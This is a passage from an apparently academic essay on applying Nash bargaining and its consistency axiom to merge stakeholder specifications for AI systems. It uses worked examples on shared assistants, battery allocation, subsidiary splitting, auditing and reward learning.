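This subtraction gives up scale invariance, one of the main advantages of the Nash product. Suppose following a rule gives a product of 10 and uses 1 unit of computation, while simulating a bargain gives 12 and uses 4. The rule is better, by 9 to 8. If we measure one party's utility in units half as large, the products double to 20 and 24, and simulation becomes better, by 20 to 19. The choice of method therefore depends on an arbitrary unit. To avoid this, someone would have to decide how much computation a given gain to each party is worth.

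Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could make language models reason in these ways. They developed the prompts on 130 cases, then evaluated them on 240 new ones about decisions an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague cannot be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects.

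They gave four models each of four prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Amount of text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Reasonable, but lower on hard cases | Very little |
| Follow the relevant rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Little |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect on both | The most |
| First choose between rules and a bargain | High on easy cases, better than rules on hard ones | In between |

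The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from the last prompt. The results show that models can reason about mutual benefit when told to. They are weaker evidence that real stakeholders would accept the answers, because the researchers decided which answers were correct, using the same idea of a simulated bargain. The test also didn't require a model to work out each party's utility and find the Nash solution.

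### Nash products in training

Other researchers have used Nash products to balance goals while training a model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a way to apply an existing method, Nash-MTL, to language models. Here the "parties" are training objectives, such as helpfulness and brevity. For each objective m, the method computes a gradient gₘ, the direction in which a small change to the model would improve that objective fastest. It combines these into one step,

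Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … ,

with the weights chosen so that αₘ(gₘ · Δ) is approximately 1 for every objective. The term gₘ · Δ is the improvement that the step brings to objective m, so an objective that gains little gets a large weight. This is the condition for the step to maximise the product of the improvements among all steps of the same length.

For example, suppose two objectives have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 3). Adding them gives a step of (1, 3), which strongly favours the second. The Nash weights of 1 and 1/3 give a step of (1, 1) instead. Multiplying the second objective's scores by any positive number would not change this step.

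Each step is a Nash bargaining problem in which the utilities are the improvements, the feasible set contains the possible steps, and the disagreement point is to leave the model unchanged. A series of these bargains need not reach the same outcome as a single bargain over all the steps together, as with the building payment that arrived in instalments.

The parties are closer to being groups of people in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), which studies generative models that developers retrain on selected outputs from earlier versions. Suppose two groups with different preferences select the outputs, with weights q and 1 − q. If the outputs they favour are far enough apart, repeated retraining leads to the distribution that maximises a weighted Nash product.

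A simple case shows what this means. If a is the share of outputs that suit the first group, and each group's utility is proportional to its own share, the product is

aᑫ(1 − a)¹⁻ᑫ,

which is largest when a = q. A group with 30 per cent of the weight thus gets 30 per cent of the outputs. In simulations with q between 0.1 and 0.9, the final shares matched this prediction when the two kinds of output were far apart and fitted it less closely when they were nearer together. The Nash product here describes where a process of selection ends. It does not by itself give a reason to think the result fair.

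Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a model to propose divisions of utility directly. Models that learn from human negotiations also learn to settle for poor deals, so they steered the last stages of generation away from proposals that give anyone less than their disagreement payoff or that have a low Nash product. Every proposal gave each party at least its disagreement payoff. On a measure of closeness to the Nash solution, the method scored 99.45 per cent on artificial problems, but 88.67 and 54.24 per cent on two collections of human negotiations, even though the data included the parties' circumstances.

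Singh and colleagues justify the target with Nash's original four axioms and the bargaining game of alternating offers. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a method for assigning credit when training on human preferences, also introduces the Nash solution through those four axioms. Among these authors, only Treutlein argues from consistency.

### Turning specifications into a bargaining problem

Applying any axiom requires each party's utility for every way the system might behave, a disagreement point and a feasible set. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework supplies only some of these.

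Suppose an AI system runs a large battery on a power grid. A hospital wants to get through the year without a power cut, and a households' association wants bills to stay below a certain level. If the battery stands idle, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.90 and 0.50. If the system reserves a share t of the battery for the hospital, they become

0.90 + 0.08t and 0.90 − 0.40t.

These probabilities are the scores of the two parties' specifications. They can serve as utilities if each party cares only whether its requirement is met, as the chance of winning did in Roth and Malouf's lottery experiments. If the hospital also cares how long a power cut lasts, it needs a more detailed utility function.

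If the battery stands idle unless the parties agree, their gains are 0.08t and 0.40(1 − t). The product is largest at t = ½, which gives scores of 0.94 and 0.70. Multiplying the scores themselves, without subtracting the disagreement payoffs, would give the hospital none of the battery. Other assumptions lead to other outcomes:

| Assumption | Share reserved for the hospital | Hospital's score | Households' score |
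|---|---|---|---|
| The battery stands idle without agreement | 1/2 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Without agreement, the hospital would buy a generator and reach 0.92 | 5/8 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| The law requires a score of at least 0.96 for the hospital | 3/4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| The households have two associations instead of one | 1/3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Being able to buy a generator helps the hospital even though it never buys one. In practice, the parties may disagree about what would happen without a deal. They might end up with no AI system, an older one or a separate system for each party. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing may be a sensible baseline for measuring harm, but it is not necessarily what the parties would do if their talks failed.

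The parties might also choose a fallback to put pressure on one another. Treutlein shows that if the disagreement point reflects such threats, the Nash solution can be worse than what the parties would get by pursuing their own goals. He also finds that some parties can sometimes do better by leaving and making a smaller deal among themselves, which for AI could mean building their own system.

In the third row, the law turns the hospital's wish into a fixed limit on the feasible set. Dalrymple and colleagues' permissible ranges work the same way. A party whose demand becomes a limit can do better than one whose demand only enters the Nash product, so each party will want its own demands treated as limits. Some demands, such as a ban on making pathogens, clearly should be limits. But the bargaining solution cannot determine which other demands should be, because the feasible set must be defined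 before the solution can be applied.

In the last row, two associations with the same specification have twice the weight of one, so it matters who counts as a party. Treutlein considers a similar case, in which two parties with identical goals share a surplus with a third. He criticises the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for giving the pair's goals only half of the surplus, whereas Nash's rule would give them two thirds. Two thirds seems right if the two are separate people, but if they are companies under one owner, Nash's rule rewards the owner for registering more companies.

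*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) requires much less information. It treats an AI system as a social choice function, which selects an output based on the stated preferences of stakeholder groups. These preferences can take any form, which makes it easier to include people who can express an opinion but not a utility function. The Nash solution cannot use such opinions until someone translates them into utilities.

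Even with precise specifications, each score depends on the world model. If the hospital's engineers think the battery is less reliable than the grid operator does, the two will calculate different scores for the same policy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models that give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The parties must then decide whether to bargain over the worst case or some other value in the range.

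The feasible set should contain only policies that developers can build and the verifier can check. Policies may choose actions at random, which helps make the set convex, as Lensberg's theorem requires. But the hospital might refuse a lottery over who gets the battery in an emergency, and excluding lotteries can make the set nonconvex.

Finally, the parties have to turn the bargain back into a specification the verifier can check. Dalrymple and colleagues want scores to be bounded so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and has no reason to keep optimising. An instruction to maximise the Nash product could keep the system searching for small improvements. The parties could instead calculate the solution once and use it to set minimum scores, such as 0.94 for the hospital and 0.70 for the households. No feasible policy can exceed one of these minimums without falling short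 of the other, which leaves no room for error, so the parties might agree to set both slightly lower.

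## What consistency would demand of a merged AI specification

A merged specification may stay in force for years, during which some of the parties that negotiated it will settle, withdraw or disappear, and others will want to reopen it. Consistency applies to these situations, but the usual examples involve people who take their share and leave, which is harder for parties who live under the same AI system.

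Suppose three organisations share an assistant that answers medical questions. Under specification A it answers directly, and under specification B it refers the person to a doctor. Parties 1 and 3 want A, and party 2 wants B. The assistant follows A with probability t on each request. A party's utility is the probability that the assistant handles a request as that party wants. Without an agreement there is no assistant, which is worth zero to everyone. The utilities are therefore

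(t, 1 − t, t).

The Nash solution maximises t²(1 − t). The slope of this product is 2t − 3t², which is zero at t = 2/3, so the payoffs are (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

### What it means to leave a shared system

Unlike the bricklayer, who takes 40 of the 100 in the building contract and leaves, party 3 cannot take away its share of the assistant, because that share is the same probability t that party 1 receives. The outcome after party 3 stops negotiating depends on the obligations the others still have to it.

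If party 3 is guaranteed at least 2/3, parties 1 and 2 can choose any t from 2/3 to 1. The product of their payoffs, t(1 − t), falls as t rises above 1/2, so within this range it is largest at t = 2/3. Nash's rule therefore leaves the specification unchanged, which is all that consistency requires.

If parties 1 and 2 drop party 3's interests, they can choose any t, and Nash's rule gives t = 1/2. Party 2 gains and party 1 loses. If party 3's members still use the assistant, they lose a quarter of their payoff without taking part in the decision. This doesn't violate consistency, because the axiom applies only when the absent party keeps its agreed payoff.

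Party 3 might also leave in the ordinary sense, for example by buying its own assistant. That leaves one party on each side, and t = 1/2 looks reasonable, although party 1 loses because its ally has gone. A permanent guarantee to party 3 would protect party 1, but the assistant would go on serving an organisation that no longer uses it. Guarantees also accumulate, so if party 2 settles too, with 1/3, t is fixed and party 1 cannot change it. An agreement meant to last therefore has to state when a guarantee lapses, which consistency does not determine.

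Engineers may find it easier to freeze text than payoffs. Suppose the specification has two clauses, each covering half of the requests, and the assistant follows A with probability 2/3 under both. If engineers guarantee party 3's payoff, the other parties can rewrite both clauses as long as the average probability stays at 2/3 or more. If engineers freeze one clause instead, the other parties can rewrite only the second, so the average must stay between 1/3 and 5/6.

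| What party 3 keeps | Range of t open to parties 1 and 2 | Nash solution for the two |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed payoff | 2/3 to 1 | 2/3 |
| A guaranteed payoff and one frozen clause | 2/3 to 5/6 | 2/3 |
| One frozen clause only | 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

The second row leaves fewer options than the first, but the outcome is the same. This holds for any specification. The original agreement has the largest product of all three parties' gains among all the specifications they could have written. Freezing clauses removes alternatives but keeps that agreement available. If a remaining specification gave parties 1 and 2 a larger product while party 3 received at least its old payoff, the product for all three would also be larger, which is impossible.

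The same argument supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nakada and Nakamura observe that such a condition is natural when a rule has an explicit objective function, because the rule's choice beats every other option on that objective. They add that a single objective is hard to construct when several criteria matter, so a committee that weighs criteria case by case may not satisfy the condition.

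In the third row, freezing one clause does not secure party 3's payoff, because the open clause still affects that party. The remaining parties can lower t to 1/2 by following A on only a third of the requests under the open clause. Frozen text protects an absent party only if the open clauses do not affect its payoff, or if the party is also guaranteed a minimum payoff.

### What a consistent rule offers

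With a guarantee in place, party 3 is safe whatever rule the others use. Consistency protects parties 1 and 2 from each other.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shows what could otherwise happen. Each party's maximum is 1, so the rule gives everyone the same payoff, with t = 1/2. If party 3 then accepts a guaranteed 1/2, the others can choose any t from 1/2 to 1, so party 1's maximum is still 1 but party 2's falls to 1/2. The rule gives both the same fraction of these maxima, which moves t to 2/3. Party 3's guarantee therefore reduces party 2's payoff by a third.

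This is worse on a shared system than in the building contract, because party 3 also benefits. Its guarantee is only 1/2, but the assistant now follows A two-thirds of the time. Parties 1 and 3 could plan this from the start, with one settling early so that the other can reopen the deal, though they would gain nothing by it under Nash's rule.

A consistent rule also lets some of the parties rework their part of the text without bringing back everyone else. In the version with two clauses, parties 1 and 2 could replace the two probabilities of 2/3 with 1 and 1/3. The average stays the same, so party 3 has no reason to object, and applying the rule again gives the same payoffs. Parties 1 and 2 need to know their own utilities and party 3's guaranteed minimum, but not how party 3 bargained or what else it would have accepted.

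This has some practical value when a verifier must check the agreement. A settled party's payoff can become a minimum score, like those in the earlier battery example, and later negotiations can treat it as one more limit. The alternative is to store the negotiation's history and consult it whenever someone proposes a change.

### What an auditor can learn from pairs

If the developers claim to have used Nash's rule, an auditor can test the claim on two parties at a time, and a single failure shows that the specification is not the Nash solution. At t = 0.4, for instance, the specification fails because applying Nash's rule to parties 1 and 2, with party 3's payoff fixed at 0.4, would move them to 1/2.

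A specification can pass all the pairwise tests and still be far from the Nash solution. The choice between A and B has the same feasible payoffs as the earlier example from *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, so every t from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1 passes. At t = 0.9, no pair would change the specification, although party 2 gets only 0.1.

Holding either ally's payoff fixed here keeps the other's from falling. Stakeholders are often allies, so an auditor should expect such cases.

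There is a complete test, but it involves all the parties at once. Let x be the payoffs under examination, and for every feasible vector y add up the ratios

y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ + … + yₙ/xₙ.

For a convex feasible set and positive payoffs, x is the Nash solution exactly when this sum never exceeds n. The ratios come from the plane tangent to the constant-product surface at x, as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. At t = 2/3, the sum is 3 for every mixture of A and B, so the specification passes. At t = 0.9, it fails because always following B would make the sum 0 + 10 + 0 = 10. An auditor who can calculate everyone's payoffs should use this test. An auditor who can see only part of the agreement can use pairwise checks, which can find errors but can't certify that there are none.

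### One organisation or many people

Suppose k parties want A and one wants B. The Nash solution maximises tᵏ(1 − t), so

t = k/(k + 1).

With nine parties behind A, the assistant follows A 90 per cent of the time. That is defensible if the parties are nine patients, but a company could raise its share of the time, t, from 1/2 to 9/10 by registering nine subsidiaries.

When one participant creates many identities, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces the idea to Douceur (2002) and notes that economists study the same problem under the name false-name manipulation. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) distinguishes methods that combine the utilities of different groups, some with bargaining objectives, from methods designed for parties who may misreport their preferences to influence the model. A party that splits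 into subsidiaries is harder to catch than one that misreports, because each subsidiary can state its preferences truthfully.

No anonymous rule can solve this problem, because nine patients and nine subsidiaries with the same utilities produce feasible sets of the same shape. Any remedy needs information that Lensberg's model leaves out, namely which parties belong together.

Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, study a rule that uses this information. The parties come in groups, and the rule raises each party's gain to the power 1/c before multiplying, where c is the size of its group. Every group then has a total weight of 1. If parties 1 and 3 form a group, the product is

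t^(1/2) × t^(1/2) × (1 − t) = t(1 − t),

and t returns to 1/2. Chae and Heidhues had derived the rule from axioms in 2004. One of these requires that a group of identical members get the same result when a single delegate bargains for them, which is what one would want for subsidiaries.

For nine patients, however, the same rule gives nine people no more weight than one. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise a whole family of solutions in between. They use a consistency axiom together with some invariance and monotonicity properties, and find that a group's bargaining power must be proportional to c raised to some constant power α, which can be zero or any positive number. If bargaining power enters as an exponent in the Nash product, the share of requests on which the assistant follows A is:

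| Parties behind A | α = 1 (count heads) | α = 1/2 | α = 0 (count groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Consistency therefore does not determine how much size should count. Size probably should not count the same for people as for companies, but a single α would treat them alike.

A rule that counts groups is also consistent only if it keeps the original weights after parties leave. Suppose three parties divide 100 in money, with parties 1 and 3 as one group. The group rule gives them 25 each and gives party 2 50. Party 3 then leaves with its 25. If the arbiter treats party 1 as a group of one, the remaining 75 is split equally, and party 1 gains 12.5 because its partner left. If party 1 instead keeps its original weight of one half, the shares stay at 25 and 50, as consistency requires.

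Parties will not volunteer the information either. Two allies get t = 2/3 if they register separately but only 1/2 as a group, so each has a reason to deny the connection. Comparing their specifications will not reliably reveal the connection. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* makes this point about evidence: identical reports can come from independent observations, and very different reports can come from a single observation. Similarly, many patients may independently ask for the same thing, and one company can word its demand in many ways. Someone therefore has to check ownership or identity outside the bargaining model.

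Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, linked copies of this kind to weighted Nash solutions. In the example, k copies of one party have the same effect as a single party whose gain is raised to the power k in the product. An arbiter who intends to give one stakeholder more weight can therefore do so openly, without inventing extra parties.

Copies of options, by contrast, do not affect the Nash solution, because two wordings with the same payoffs are the same point in the feasible set. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why such copies are a problem for the usual way of training language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score for each response. In an idealised version, the scores rank responses by how often people prefer them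 to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Near-copies of one answer make that answer a more frequent opponent and so change the scores of all the others.

### Specifications that cannot be mixed

So far the assistant has been free to follow A on some requests and B on others. A regulator might forbid this on the grounds that patients with the same question should get the same treatment. Some choices are made only once, such as whether to give a system access to a hospital's drug orders. In either case, t can only be 0 or 1.

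The payoffs are (0, 1, 0) under B and (1, 0, 1) under A. Both Nash products are zero, so maximizing the product does not determine which to choose. Lensberg's theorem does not apply either, because his definition of a bargaining problem requires an agreement that makes every party better off than disagreement, and there is none here.

Besides convexity, Lensberg's model assumes that some feasible outcome gives every party more than its disagreement payoff. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) keeps this assumption, though it allows non-convex feasible sets and extends Nash's theory to subgroups that can act alone, which Lensberg's model excludes. If no such outcome exists, any agreement leaves at least one party no better off, and a theory that requires everyone's consent has little to offer.

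Small changes then have large effects. Suppose a cautious specification C is worth 0.01 to each of the three parties. The product of these values is one millionth, which is more than zero, so the Nash solution selects C even though A would give two of the parties a hundred times as much.

Or suppose each side gains a little even when it loses. If A is worth 0.1 to party 2 and B is worth 0.1 to parties 1 and 3, the products are 0.1 for A and 0.01 for B, so A wins. If A is worth 0.01 to party 2 and B is worth 0.2 to the others, the products are 0.01 and 0.04, so B wins. The choice depends on the losers' small gains, which are probably the hardest numbers to estimate. An arbiter would do better to look for a way to divide the decision, perhaps by type of question or by site, or to let the winners compensate the losers.

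Lotteries do not guarantee a compromise either. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, a voting method that picks a probability distribution over responses which no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. When one option defeats every other by majority, the method gives it a probability of 1. Two of the three parties prefer A, so the assistant would always follow A and party 2 would get nothing. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, leads to the same lottery for a fixed prompt with finitely many responses and no regularisation. It is named after Nash's equilibrium for non-cooperative games, which is different from his bargaining solution, where t = 2/3.

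### New information

Consistency relates an agreement to the reduced problems derived from the same feasible set, so it does not apply when the parties learn something that changes the set.

Some discoveries don't change the Nash solution. Suppose parties 1 and 3 learn that direct answers are half as useful to them as they had thought. Their utilities become t/2, which divides the product by four but leaves the best t at 2/3. This follows from scale invariance, which also means that parties 1 and 3 bear the whole loss.

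Other discoveries change the agreement. Suppose the developers add a telephone line to a pharmacist, which is worth 0.2 to party 2 under either specification and nothing to the others. The utilities become (t, 1.2 − t, t), and the product t²(1.2 − t) is largest at t = 0.8. If the three parties renegotiate, the payoffs are (0.8, 0.4, 0.8). Party 2 keeps only a third of the line's benefit because the others can ask for concessions in return.

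If party 3 has already settled for a guaranteed 2/3, and parties 1 and 2 alone apply Nash's rule to the new situation, t stays at 2/3 and party 2 keeps the full 0.2. Both procedures use a consistent rule, but their results for party 2 differ by 0.13. The axiom doesn't determine which procedure to use, because it doesn't specify whether new information should reopen an agreement with everyone or only with those who have not settled.

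This seems a serious limitation for AI specifications. Developers replace models, testers find new failures, and the world model that a verifier relies on will need correction. Over a few years, such changes are likely to cause more disputes than departing parties do. The parties could agree in advance on what would justify renegotiation and what its starting point would be, but they would get little guidance from consistency in writing that clause.

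### Refusing to compare gains

Leximin is also consistent, as its characterisation showed. In the example it gives everyone 1/2. If party 3 settles for 1/2, the other two can only raise t, which would hurt the worse-off one, so they keep t unchanged. Leximin would also give everyone 1/2 if nine or a hundred parties backed A, so a company gains nothing by splitting, but a hundred real people also get no benefit from their numbers.

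An arbiter who prefers 2/3 to 1/2 therefore has to rely on scale invariance, and so must refuse to compare the parties' gains.

That refusal can look wrong when the stakes are very unequal. Suppose direct answers are a convenience for parties 1 and 3, while party 2 represents patients for whom a mistake could be dangerous. If one could say that party 2 has ten times as much at stake, the utilities would be (t, 10(1 − t), t), but the Nash solution would still be t = 2/3.

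Those who do compare, however, must also choose a rule. Leximin equalises the gains at t = 10/11, so the patients, who have the most at stake, get their way least often because they need fewer referrals to gain as much as the others. The utilitarian sum, 2t + 10(1 − t), is largest at t = 0, which gives the patients everything. The two rules depart from Nash's solution in opposite directions, and a stakeholder who knows the rule in advance has a reason to exaggerate or play down its stake. Scale invariance removes that incentive, which may be the best argument for it where the parties distrust one another. Where they agree that one side faces a grave harm, it is easier to set a fixed limit that prevents the harm than to rely on the bargaining rule to account for it.

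Although Nash's rule is scale invariant, it still depends on how strongly each party prefers one option to another, measured on that party's own scale. Simple votes do not contain this information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot show which of two responses is better under a more egalitarian objective, such as the Nash product. An indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing preferences produce the same votes. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild structural conditions.

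### The voting axiom of the same name

Voting theorists use "consistency" for a different requirement, also known as reinforcement. It says that if two separate electorates choose the same option from the same list, they must also choose it when they vote together. Anyone who combines bargaining theory with social choice to design a specification will encounter both axioms.

The Nash product satisfies the voting axiom when the two groups share one set of options and every party keeps the same fallback. For each option o, let G(o) be the product of gains in one group and H(o) the product in the other. The merged group's product is G(o)H(o). If o* maximises both G and H, then

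G(o)H(o) ≤ G(o*)H(o*)

for every option o, so o* is also best for the merged group. When both maxima are positive, another option can tie with o* only if each group separately would have accepted it too.

In the example, parties 1 and 2 would choose t = 1/2 on their own, and so would party 3 paired with a new party 4 that wants B. Together the four maximise t²(1 − t)², which again gives 1/2. The axiom does not apply when the groups disagree. For example, parties 1 and 2 choose 1/2, party 3 alone chooses 1, and all three together choose 2/3.

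The voting axiom covers people joining a group with nobody's payoff fixed, while the bargaining axiom covers some parties settling and the rest having to leave those parties' payoffs unchanged. A rule can satisfy one and violate the other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximises the smallest fraction of its maximum payoff that any party receives. If an option does this in each of two groups, no other option can do better in the merged group, so it remains among the best. But the same rule violates the bargaining axiom, because it moved t from 1/2 to 2/3 when party 3 settled.

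The idealised form of reward learning that Halpern and colleagues describe also satisfies the voting axiom. If two populations of annotators judge the same responses, a response's Borda score in the merged population is a weighted average of its scores in the two, so a response that ranks first in both also ranks first in the merged population. This can reassure a developer who pools feedback from two countries that already agree. It does not protect party 2, because two of the three parties prefer A, so the learned score would rank A first.
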